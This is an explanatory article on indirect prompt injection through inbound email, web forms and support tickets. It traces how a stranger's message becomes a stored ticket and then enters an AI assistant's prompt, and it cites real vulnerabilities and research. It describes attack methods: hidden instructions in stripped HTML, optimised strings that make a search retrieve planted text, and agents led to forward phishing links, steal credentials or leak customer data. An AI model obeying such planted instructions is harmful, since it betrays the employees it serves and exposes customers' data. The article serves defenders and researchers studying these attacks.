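# Prompt injection through inbound email and support tickets

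## The path from an outside message to an AI assistant

Prompt injection through inbound email is an attack on the software that organisations build around AI language models. An outsider writes to an organisation, usually at a published address, and includes text meant for the AI assistant that the staff use. Hours or weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the message or search records that include it, and the planted text changes what the assistant answers or does. Support desks are an obvious target because their purpose is to take mail from strangers.

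### Models, assistants, agents and tools

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It computes which token is likely to come next from all the tokens so far, adds it and repeats. The text the model receives for one answer is called the prompt. An assistant is a product feature that uses a language model to summarise, answer questions or draft text for a user.

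On its own, a model can only write. It can list the steps of an office task (open the calendar, create the ticket, send the email), but the user has to carry them out by hand, as the Agentic AI Foundation's blog post *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (September 2026) describes. Tools remove that limit by giving the model functions it can call, such as reading a ticket, querying a database or sending an email. The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding program runs it, and the result goes back into the prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, calls a system an agent when it runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sets further requirements, including plans and a state that persists across turns. The loop matters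 most for a support desk, because a tool that reads tickets puts a stranger's words into the prompt, just as an employee would by pasting them there.

Each link between a model and a business system used to need its own code. In 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP, a common standard for these links. According to LeMagIT's *IA en entreprise*, a French trade report of July 2026, Anthropic has since handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, and the Python and TypeScript kits for building on it have passed a billion downloads a month. A business can now connect a helpdesk, a code repository and a customer database to the same assistant with little effort.

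### Instructions and data in one stream

The prompt for a ticket summary combines text from at least three sources: the assistant developer's standing instructions, an employee's request, and a customer's ticket. Before the model runs, the software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens. Developers put labels between the parts, but the labels are tokens too, and training gives the model only a tendency to treat the text on either side of them differently.

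Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older fault that engineers learned to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them to the database as part of its own command. Parameterised queries stop this by sending the command and the visitor's values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models cannot separate instructions from data in this way because they only predict the next token. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions or mark which passages are data, but he argued that the underlying mechanism still makes no such distinction. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection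 as fully as developers can prevent SQL injection, though he presents this as a judgement about current models, not a proof. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, likewise knew of no method that works every time.

### Direct and indirect injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. People now also use it for direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing, such as someone trying to make a public chatbot drop its restrictions or print its hidden instructions. Willison prefers to call this jailbreaking and treat it separately, because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as only a risk of embarrassment for chatbot makers.

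In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. The recruiter, who is the user, has done nothing wrong, and the applicant has never used the software.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe this attack systematically. It classifies attacks by how the text arrives and what harm it does. In passive delivery, the text sits on a web page or in a document until a search retrieves it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, and the paper's example is email that a spam filter, personal assistant or mail program processes with a model. (A support ticket has features of both, since the attacker submits it and it then stays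 in storage until somebody's search retrieves it.) The harms listed in the paper include data theft, fraud, false summaries, disrupted service and messages that spread themselves.

To test these attacks, the researchers built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models, with tools to search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email written in ordinary prose acted as a computer worm. It caused the model to look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, where other assistants might read it in turn. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, by placing text in the invisible comments of a page the chatbot was reading. At that time, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed known jailbreak text, but the same kind of text took effect when it came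 in through the page.

These experiments showed that the attack was possible but gave little evidence of how often it works. The mock application served prepared content, and the paper includes sample transcripts rather than success rates. In tests on GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes program code, the planted text had considerably less effect when it was part of a larger application. The models are also long out of date. The part of the paper that has aged best is its description of the attacker as someone with no access to a system who steers it through what it reads.

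### One message in five steps

For example, a company that sells invoicing software might publish a support email address. Its helpdesk system turns every incoming email into a ticket, a record with requester, subject, body and replies. The support staff use an assistant inside the helpdesk that summarises tickets, searches old ones, looks up customer accounts and drafts answers. The company recently allowed the assistant to send those answers itself. A stranger then emails a short, believable complaint about an export that keeps failing. In another paragraph below the complaint, the stranger asks whatever AI system handles the ticket to look up a different customer's account and put the details in the reply.

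The first step is intake, where an outside sender writes the entire subject and body and the company decides only whether to accept the message. The sender has no permissions in the company's systems and needs none, because the helpdesk software creates the ticket with its own permissions.

In the second step, storage, the ticket is kept in the same database as paying customers' tickets. Staff can reassign it or change its status, but the body remains exactly what the stranger wrote. The company's rules for employees determine who can read it, and at this company everyone in support can open every ticket. The system may well record that the sender is an outsider, but this provenance (the record of who wrote a text and how it arrived) is stored in a separate field, and the model receives it only if a developer has arranged for that.

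In the third step, the text enters the prompt. An employee may open the ticket and ask for a summary. Or she may ask a general question about export failures, and retrieval (the search step that selects stored content for the prompt) picks out this ticket among others, though she may never have seen it. The prompt now contains text from the developer, the employee and the stranger, and the search usually runs with the employee's permissions. According to *Security threats in agentic systems*, part of the security documentation for GitLab, a platform for software developers, GitLab's chat agents have the same access to its resources as the user who started the session. Its automated flows, which run without a person watching, act under a composite identity that combines a service account and the human user.

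In the fourth step, the model generates the answer as a single continuation of everything in the prompt, so no one party controls the wording. The employee sees the answer in her company's own interface, which does not show whose text shaped which sentence. The answer can contain anything the assistant could fetch with her permissions. If the planted paragraph has taken effect, the draft reply includes another customer's account details, but she can still catch this by reading the draft closely.

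That chance may disappear in the fifth step, action. The model emits a call to the tool that sends replies, and the helpdesk executes it with the employee's credentials or those of a service account, which the tool checks and finds valid. The official specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It also states that a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, but in technical standards that word marks a recommendation, so a developer can leave out the confirmation and still conform. GitLab asks chat users to approve any call that writes data, but lets its automated flows proceed without approval inside a sandbox. An earlier demonstration against the software company Atlassian's MCP server, summarised by Willison (2025) in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, followed the whole sequence.

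### The confused deputy

The paragraph about the other customer's account still has the same author, but it began with no authority and now carries that of a support employee. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with authority that someone without that authority manages to control.

The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file in which the compiler would save debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user supplied the name of that file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write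 there.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. He found no faulty line of code. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they already held one.

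The support desk's assistant is in a worse position than the compiler was. Tymshare's user started the program and supplied only a file name, at a point in the code that an engineer could find. The stranger with the export problem never runs the assistant, but sends it what amounts to an order in the same stream as the employee's orders. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says that one can reduce the risk and the damage but not remove the fault. He repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the invoicing company applied this rule strictly, the assistant could summarise the stranger's ticket but could not open anyone else's account while doing so. This would be safe, but the company would lose a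 good part of what it bought the assistant for.

*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) names agent identity and enterprise security among the protocol's priorities for coming releases. Such work can let a tool identify which agent is calling and on whose behalf. It does not by itself show whether the request came from the employee or from a ticket she asked about, because her credentials are the same in both cases.

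### The lethal trifecta

Willison attributes the risk of data theft to a combination of three properties that he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can make a system with all three fetch private data and send it to them, which is called exfiltration. The data can leave through an email, a web request, an image that loads from the attacker's server, or a link that the user clicks.

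Support staff read strangers' mail, consult customer records and write back, so an assistant that helps with the whole job must be able to do all three. The combination can also arise without anyone choosing it. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources, and a ticket reader, an account lookup and a mail sender may each look harmless to the vendor that supplies it.

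GitLab uses the same phrase but replaces Willison's third element, external communication, with autonomous action without human approval, although the risk table in its documentation goes back to external communication. The difference matters because an attacker who wants the assistant to delete tickets doesn't need a way to send data out, only a tool that can write and no human checking its actions. Under Willison's version, a system that can't send data out would correctly count as safe from theft, but the deletions wouldn't be covered. A false summary requires even less, only untrusted content and a reader who believes the result.

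### An attacker without an account

Security advisories call an attacker unauthenticated when the attack requires no login. To attack the invoicing company, the stranger needs no account, password or customer number, only the contact address published on the company's website. The employee who triggers the attack by asking for a summary is authenticated.

Ordinary phishing also starts with an email from a stranger, but it has to persuade a person to click a link, give up a password or pay an invoice. Staff training and warning banners help people resist that persuasion, but a planted instruction does not need to persuade the employee. Even if the employee distrusts the message or never opens it, the attack may still succeed if the assistant retrieves the ticket to answer a different question. Practitioners call an attack "zero-click" when the victim does not have to open or click anything.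 Having an assistant may even increase the employee's risk if they read its summary instead of the email.

Phishing and prompt injection can also be combined. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the AI assistant. Greshake and colleagues had earlier described another combination, in which the assistant persuades the user. Planted text led Bing Chat to tell its user about a free gift card and urge them to click the link quickly. The researchers suspected that people might trust such an offer more from a search engine than from an email.

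## How a stranger's email or web form becomes a record inside the company

When the stranger's complaint about the failing export arrives at the invoicing company, a program turns it into a ticket before any employee sees it. GitLab documents this process in some detail for its Service Desk feature, as do Atlassian for Jira Service Management and Zendesk for its customer service platform, which is common among large companies. The three products differ mainly in how they identify a message's author and match the message to a conversation.

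### From the mailbox to the ticket

An email has headers, a body and sometimes attachments. The headers are labelled lines such as From, To, Subject and Reply-To. The sender's mail program writes these, and the servers that relay the message add a few more.

The helpdesk first looks in the headers for its own address. GitLab's *Incoming email* lists eight places to check, starting with To and ending with Cc, because a forwarded message or a blind copy may not have the address in the To line. Part of the address is a key that identifies the project where the ticket goes. GitLab's *Debugging Service Desk*, a guide for the company's own engineers, describes a production fault that began when messages from Google Groups stopped including one of these headers.

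GitLab's *Configure Service Desk* explains that anyone who writes to the address creates a confidential ticket with the email's content, and *Use Service Desk* says the sender needs to know nothing about the GitLab installation. GitLab ignores messages whose headers mark them as automatic, so that another company's out-of-office reply doesn't open a ticket. Almost every other message becomes a ticket, although GitLab recommends adding a spam filter. The "confidential" label means that only project members with certain roles can read the ticket, and it has no bearing on whether the content is reliable. In a private project, a maintainer can lift that limit so that every member can read the ticket.

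The email's subject line becomes the ticket's title and the body becomes its description, with any attachments stored alongside. A company can have GitLab append a template to every new description, such as a checklist for support staff. The description then contains both the stranger's words and the company's, separated only by layout.

Next, the helpdesk needs a requester, the person it will treat as the customer. GitLab usually uses the address in the From header, according to GitLab's *External participants*. Zendesk uses the Reply-To header if there is one, even if it differs from the From address, because Reply-To is where the author wants to receive answers. In both cases, the sender supplies the address.

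The helpdesk then replies automatically. GitLab's standard message thanks the sender and gives the ticket number, which also confirms to an attacker that the text is now in the system. The stranger is now an "external participant", GitLab's term for someone without an account who takes part by email, and is emailed every public comment on the ticket. An assistant allowed to post public comments on the ticket can therefore send email to the stranger, even if it has no mail tool.

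If the stranger writes again, the software must classify the message as a reply or a new request. Jira checks the sender, subject and headers, according to Atlassian's *How the email request processor decides*. Zendesk checks the headers for the identifiers of earlier emails, and also looks for an encoded ticket ID in the message body or the recipient address. GitLab gives each ticket a reply address with a 32-character key.

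The key is too long to guess, but everyone who has received a notification has a copy. GitLab notes that after staff remove someone from a ticket, that person can still add comments by replying to old notifications. At Zendesk, an email can join the wrong conversation by accident. One cause, according to Zendesk's *Why does the email thread into the wrong ticket*, is that the email contains an encoded ID from another ticket, as might happen when a customer pastes in old correspondence.

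When a support system threads replies into an existing ticket, an attacker can add a prompt injection to a conversation that staff may already have read and judged harmless. The reply can also bring an old ticket back to their attention. When an external participant comments on a closed ticket, GitLab can be set to reopen it, mention the responsible employees in an internal comment and add the ticket to their to-do lists. An employee who returns to a long thread weeks later has a good reason to ask for a summary.

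### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

Because senders fill in the From field themselves, they can put someone else's address there. Receiving servers use three standards to detect this.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list is stored in DNS, the public directory computers use to look up domains. The receiving server checks whether the machine delivering a message is on the list for the domain in the "envelope" return address, which the servers exchange before the message itself. That domain may differ from the one in the From field.

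With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the message's body and selected headers. The receiver checks the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes in DNS. A valid signature shows that this domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signing domain may differ from the one in the From field.

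DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) checks the From address that people see. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in that address. The domain's owner can also publish a policy for messages that fail. With the strictest policy, "reject", the owner asks receivers not to deliver mail that the domain didn't send, according to Veeraraghavan's *Important update to the Zendesk DMARC policy*. The policy has an effect only if the receiving server checks it.

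None of this stops a stranger who writes under their own name. They can register a domain, list their server in its SPF record, publish a key, sign the message and put the same domain in the From field. The message passes all three checks, as it should, because it did come from that domain. A free webmail account works equally well because the provider handles the records and signatures.

A DMARC pass identifies the domain that sent a message. It doesn't show whether the writer is a customer or authorize them to direct the company's software. Mail administrators treat a pass as limited evidence, and Google notes that receivers may quarantine or reject messages that pass DMARC. Designers should be equally cautious about letting an assistant trust authenticated mail more than other mail.

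The checks are still worth having on a support desk because they make it harder to impersonate an existing customer, but they are optional at Zendesk. When a company turns them on, Zendesk suspends mail that fails and holds it for review. It can also mark a comment with a warning that the message may not have come from the address shown. When the checks are off, forged messages can become ordinary tickets, according to Zendesk. A DMARC pass applies only to the From domain, so it doesn't by itself confirm a requester whose address Zendesk took from Reply-To.

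Forwarding makes the checks harder to use. Many companies forward their support address to the helpdesk, and the forwarding server is usually not on the original sender's SPF list, so legitimate mail can fail. A fourth standard, ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), lets a forwarding server pass on the results of its own checks. An update that Zendesk (2025) announced in August 2025 lets companies choose different levels of protection for different inbound routes. Zendesk recommends starting with mail that arrives directly and testing before extending the checks to forwarded mail.

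### Web forms and sales leads

These standards don't apply to web forms. The visitor's browser sends the text straight to a web server, so there is no incoming email to check, and the sender's address is whatever the visitor types into the form.

In October 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of ticket notifications within a few hours from companies that use Zendesk, including Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Somebody had submitted requests in his name, and the companies' automatic replies went to him. A Zendesk spokeswoman said that the company recommends accepting tickets only from verified users, but that some customers allow anonymous requests for business reasons, and that an anonymous visitor can enter any email address. Another wave began on January 18, 2026, according to emailexpert (2026). Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk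 to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* found no reports of malicious links in the messages, and their purpose remained unclear.

The senders used the helpdesks to fill other people's inboxes. Each notification came from a new ticket, so the companies also accumulated records with a subject line chosen by a stranger and a requester who had never written to them. An assistant that later searched a company's tickets would find these among the real ones. That is an inference from how the forms work, since the reports are about unwanted mail and not about AI.

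Marketing websites have similar forms for prospective buyers, with fields for a name, an employer and a message. The software stores each submission in the sales database as a lead, a record of a possible customer. Researchers have attacked Salesforce's AI agents through such a form. Lead forms are harder to restrict than support forms because their purpose is to attract people the company doesn't know yet. A company could ask visitors to confirm their email address, but an attacker with a working mailbox can do that too.

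### How the record of origin gets lost

A new ticket usually contains fairly good information about where it came from. Problems start with how the software displays that information and what people do with the ticket afterwards.

In GitLab, an internal user called the Support Bot creates the ticket on the stranger's behalf. According to GitLab, the bot also appeared as the author of comments that arrived by email up to version 16.0. One user complained in a GitLab *Docs* feedback item that this made the customer impossible to identify. Since version 16.1, new comments show the sender's email address, followed by "(external participant)". The change doesn't apply to older comments, so a long-running project may hold some strangers' text under the bot's name and some under the sender's address.

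The new label helps a person reading the page, but not an assistant whose tool fetches only the text of the comments. Access rights also matter, because GitLab partly hides external email addresses on public tickets from guests and people who aren't project members, both on screen and in its APIs.

More information is lost when a ticket moves between projects. If a support agent decides that the export problem is a bug and transfers the ticket to the developers' project, GitLab closes the original and makes a copy, and the customer remains a participant in both. According to the documentation, Service Desk works for staff just like ordinary GitLab issues, the entries in which developers record bugs and planned work. This is convenient for the developers, but it also makes a stranger's complaint look much like a task from a colleague.

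Copying a message from one product to another can break its link to the original thread. In *Excess tickets created with Mailbox integration*, a JetBrains support thread about its issue tracker YouTrack, a customer described forwarding messages from Zendesk into YouTrack. The first message arrived correctly, but when customer service answered a reply, YouTrack opened a new ticket. JetBrains suggested that the email probably lacked both the header and the ticket number that YouTrack uses to match replies. The developers then had a second record without the earlier messages showing where the matter began.

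The simplest way to copy a stranger's text is probably the hardest to trace. An employee pastes the text into a new issue, and the issue correctly names her as its author, but nothing in the record shows that an outsider wrote the words. David C repeats the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text. That rule would give the wrong result here, because the system would apply the employee's privileges to a stranger's instructions.

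### Earlier attacks on ticket systems

Attackers exploited companies' trust in ticket systems before AI assistants came into use. In 2017 the Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire published a method he called Ticket Trick. SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* explains that workplace chat services such as Slack let anyone with an email address at a company's domain join that company's private channels. The service sent a confirmation link to the address, on the assumption that only an employee could read it.

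GitLab gave each user a unique gitlab.com address for creating issues by email. De Ceukelaire used his to sign up for GitLab's Slack workspace, the confirmation email arrived as an issue in his project, and he followed its link into the company's internal channels. A variant worked at companies that let people open a helpdesk account without verifying their email address and then showed them every ticket sent from that address. An attacker could open an account under the address that sends a service's confirmation links, have a link sent to the company's support address, and read it in the help centre. De Ceukelaire found this and similar faults at Vimeo, Zendesk, Kayako and others, and some of the companies paid him for reporting them.

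Slack trusted the email domain, and the helpdesk let outsiders receive mail there. Each decision looked reasonable to the company that made it. GitLab now advises administrators to receive such mail on a separate domain or subdomain and not to rely on an email domain alone to prove identity. It also warns that people can use the incoming email features without two-factor authentication, even where an organisation requires it for everything else.

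In a second case, in 2024, a 15-year-old who publishes as daniel found a way to read other people's Zendesk tickets. Zendesk used predictable reply addresses built from consecutive ticket numbers, and it let anyone the requester copied into an email see the ticket's full history. He could add himself to a ticket by forging a message from the requester and copying in his own address. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-49193* (2024), which reproduces the official description from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the same causes along with inadequate detection of forged mail, and gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

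Zendesk's bug bounty programme at first rejected the report. In a reply quoted in CX Today's *Hacker Exposes Zendesk Security Flaw, Accesses Confidential Customer Info*, the company acknowledged that access to tickets was serious but classed the cause as an SPF, DKIM and DMARC issue, which its policy excluded from rewards. daniel then combined the flaw with a version of Ticket Trick to enter companies' Slack workspaces. He reported it to the companies one by one and earned more than $50,000 from them. By his own estimate, the bug affected over half of the Fortune 500, and he says he reproduced the attack on hundreds of installations.

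Zendesk confirmed a fix on July 2, 2024. It said one of its two spam filters had scored the forged messages as harmless and the other as highly suspicious, and that it hadn't been using the second filter's score in this case. It began using that score for mail that joins an existing ticket, and automatically suspending certain verification emails.

The case is relevant to AI assistants because the forged email gave the attacker access to the ticket and also added a comment to a real customer's conversation in that customer's name. Before the fix, an attacker could presumably have used this to plant an instruction that an assistant would read as the customer's own words, though nobody has demonstrated this.

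The most recent of these flaws, CVE-2026-9694, under certain conditions let someone without an account impersonate the Support Bot and insert arbitrary content through a specially crafted reply to a Service Desk email. GitLab (2026) released a fix on June 10, 2026. The fault was in how GitLab handled email templates, in which it replaces placeholders with values such as the ticket number. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Substitution Characters in GitLab* (2026) classifies it as a failure to neutralise the characters that mark such replacements. As with SQL injection, an outsider's text could act as part of the program's instructions. GitLab could repair the flaw because template syntax has fixed rules.

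The flaw affected every version from 15.9 up to the June patches, including 16.1, which began to show the real sender on emailed comments. GitLab rated it only 2.6 out of 10, partly because the attack is complex and needs some action by a user. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 4.3, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-9694*. GitLab also scored the attack as requiring low privileges, which doesn't fit its own description of the attacker as unauthenticated.

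The low score may understate the risk for a company whose assistant uses author names to decide what to trust. If a developer told the assistant to be wary of external participants but to accept messages from the Support Bot, a forged bot message would get around that rule. This too is an inference, because no one has shown CVE-2026-9694 affecting an AI assistant. An attacker may not need a forged name, though. In *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments*, joaxcar (2024) reported to GitLab that an ordinary Service Desk email from a person without an account could control the summary GitLab's AI chat gave an employee.

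## How the stored message enters the model's prompt

An instruction planted in a stored helpdesk ticket takes effect only when software copies the ticket's text into a model's prompt. Four kinds of event can cause this: an employee asks for a summary of the ticket on their screen, an employee asks about something else and a search retrieves the ticket, the helpdesk runs each new message through a model on arrival, or an AI agent works through messages on a schedule or on its own initiative.

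### Four triggers

Summarising a ticket is the simplest case. At the invoicing company, an employee opens the stranger's complaint about the failing export and clicks "summarise", and the software adds the whole ticket to the prompt. She knows which ticket the summary is about and can compare them. This isn't a zero-click attack, because she had to open the message.

With retrieval, the user doesn't choose which messages go into the prompt. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant answers questions using the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, which it calls grounding. In September 2025, Heinzelmann and Port, in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, described a similar route into Shortwave, an email program that adds an assistant to a Gmail account. Shortwave had ready-made buttons for organising the inbox and for finding urgent emails. Each button searched the inbox and passed the contents of every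 matching email to the model, so the planted message only had to be in the inbox. Practitioners call this kind of attack zero-click because the user never opened the message, even though she clicked a button. Fortune (2025) used the term in the same sense for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by sending an email.

Automatic triage runs when a ticket arrives, without anyone asking a question. According to Zendesk's *Automatically classifying tickets with intelligent triage*, the company's software labels new tickets by topic, sentiment and language, using the subject line and the first public comment, both of which a stranger writes. Email and web forms are among the channels selected by default, and a company using the software can have it reassess topic and sentiment each time the customer replies. The output is limited, though, with only five possible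 values for sentiment, for example. Zendesk calls the classifier only a "machine learning model", so it is unclear whether it could follow an instruction at all. The most likely harm is a wrong label, which matters if the company uses labels to route tickets or send automatic answers.

An agent that starts when an email arrives has far more freedom. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Any email to its inbox started the replica, which answered the attacker within seconds without any employee taking part. Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft in February 2025 and confirmed a fix in April. According to Zenity's tests, the fix was mainly a filter for planted instructions. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), published by Office 365 for IT Pros, finds the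 report sobering despite its reviewer's instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports.

Zenity advises companies to list the exact addresses that may start an agent. That is sensible for an internal mailbox, but a support desk that did this would shut out every customer who writes for the first time.

An agent may also start without a new message or request, for instance to review all open tickets each night. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may process dozens of tool outputs in one task, and that an attacker might control any of them. A nightly ticket review is especially exposed, since strangers wrote most of what the agent reads.

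By the usual definition, every trigger except the summary of an open ticket allows a zero-click attack, but the attacker's control over timing varies. Retrieval depends on an employee asking a suitable question, and the attacker can't control whether or when that happens. If an agent starts when a message arrives, the attacker sets the time by choosing when to send it.

### Retrieval by similarity

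Many assistants search for tickets by meaning rather than by matching the words of the question. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Microsoft describes the index behind Copilot as placing related items close together in a space of many dimensions.

The system computes a vector for each stored ticket in advance. When a question arrives, it computes a vector for that too and compares it with the others. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

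sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The system compares two texts using their vectors, u and v. The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of u's squared numbers. Dividing u · v by ‖u‖‖v‖ gives a score between −1 and 1, and a higher score means the texts are more alike. The system then puts the K highest-scoring tickets into the prompt, where the developer sets K.

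Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the employee's question about failing exports has the vector (4, 3), whose length is 5.

| Ticket | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| A real complaint about exports | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| A question about invoice layout | (5, 12) | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| A planted instruction alone | (−3, 4) | 0 / (5 × 5) = 0 |
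| An export complaint with the instruction below it | (12, 5) | 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |

If K is 2 and the stranger sends only the instruction, the search returns the two harmless tickets. If he puts a believable complaint above it, his ticket comes first and the question about invoice layout drops out. The instruction enters the prompt because it belongs to the same record. (Systems that cut long texts into pieces and score each piece separately might retrieve the complaint without the instruction.)

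### Whether a search finds the planted text

In many studies of indirect prompt injection, researchers ensure that the model sees the planted text. They put it in the prompt themselves, or they make it the latest email and have the user ask about the latest email. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether an ordinary question would lead the system to retrieve the planted text in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026).

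Researchers used 11 public collections of documents, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million items, with 100 questions for each. For every question, they added a single planted text and checked whether it was among the top five results. A planted text that contained only an instruction never reached the top five.

The researchers then assumed an attacker who can't read the collection or see inside the embedding model, but can send texts to the model and receive their vectors. A program searched for a short string to put in front of the instruction. It scored thousands of random candidates for similarity to the expected question, kept the best fifth, generated new candidates from those, and repeated. With strings of five to ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. In two harder collections, the rate typically passed 80% with about 15 tokens.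 Building a string cost as little as $0.21 per question on commercial embedding models.

The attack tended to fail when genuine documents closely matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A helpdesk with hundreds of real complaints about exports should therefore be harder to attack through a question about exports than through a question on a rare subject.

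All eight embedding models in the study were vulnerable when the attacker built the string for that model. Strings often worked less well on other models. One built on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings built on OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 74% across the set. If an attacker doesn't know which model a helpdesk uses, success depends partly on which model they choose to build the string on.

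A second experiment used a public archive of emails from Enron, the American energy company. The team picked one employee's mailbox, had a model write ten questions the employee might often ask, and planted one email per question. An agent could search the mailbox, send email, list contacts and run code. The agent often reworded the question before searching, sometimes heavily, but the search still returned the planted email in 98 to 100% of trials. In this mailbox, copying the expected question into the email worked as well as using the optimised string in every task but one, where the rate fell to 56% or 63% depending on the model.

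The agents didn't always follow the instructions in the emails they retrieved. They ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both from 2024. With GPT-4o, a single agent followed an instruction to send a phishing link to all contacts in more than 90% of trials, but ran a script that stole login keys in at most 4%. When several agents shared the work, the script ran in up to 80% of trials. That figure, which the paper's abstract cites, comes from the least favourable arrangement. The researchers suspect that the agent running the code trusted another agent and never saw the email.

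Chang and colleagues also tested three defences at the retrieval stage and got past all of them after adapting the planted text. They didn't test searches that combine vectors with keywords, or systems in which a second model reorders the results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

The larger uncertainty for a support desk is that each string was made for one question known in advance. An attacker can't know what an employee will type next month, but he can guess the subject, since support staff ask about the problems customers report. The finding that plain instructions are never retrieved is also little reassurance to a helpdesk, because those instructions had no relevant text around them. The researchers didn't test a convincing complaint on the same subject as the question, which an attacker would naturally send to a support address.

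### Agents that start on their own initiative

Proactive agents use what they know about a person to decide when and how to help, without a separate instruction each time. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such an agent reads text from a company with something to sell.

In one attack, the seller controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. The planted text instructs the agent to promote the product, explain why it suits this user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent fills in the personal details from information it is allowed to read. The seller never receives that information, so a rule against sending data out wouldn't stop the attack.

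The researchers used 144 synthetic test cases in each of three simulated environments, with GPT-5 as the agent and six models playing the user. They measured how often the simulated user approved the seller's product.

| Environment | Neutral text | Planted text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

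The personal explanation mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 in both roles, text that only promoted the product led to approval in 43.8% of cases. When the text also asked for a personal explanation, approval rose to 79.9%. When it asked for offers of help instead, approval fell to 34.0%. In replays, the simulated user rejected every proposal that cited the wrong configuration for that user, regardless of length.

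These rates come from models playing customers, and real people may be harder or easier to persuade. Every promoted product met the user's basic requirements, so the study doesn't show that an agent could sell something plainly unsuitable. Chang and colleagues examined how planted text reaches an agent, but this study did not. Still, it shows a weakness in asking a person to approve the result, because the user makes the final decision based on a case that the agent put together under a stranger's influence. The same could happen in a company whose agent reads suppliers' emails and suggests what to buy.

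### What staff see and what the model reads

An employee who distrusts an answer can open the ticket and look for the cause. This works only if the screen shows the text the model received.

The model often receives different text from what the employee sees. Many emails are written in HTML, the language of web pages, which mixes text with tags that control how it looks. The helpdesk stores this source text. Before showing it to anyone, the software converts it into a page and removes elements that could run code in the employee's browser, a step called sanitisation. An AI feature that takes the ticket straight from the database gets the text as it was before that step. Hidden instructions in that text then compete with the developer's own, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains.

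GitLab had this problem, now catalogued as CVE-2024-4099. On April 12, 2024, joaxcar reported it through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers for finding flaws. To demonstrate it, he set up a project with GitLab's experimental AI features turned on and emailed its Service Desk from an address that had no GitLab account. The email contained a harmless description and, inside markup that GitLab removes before display, an instruction to any model summarising the issue.

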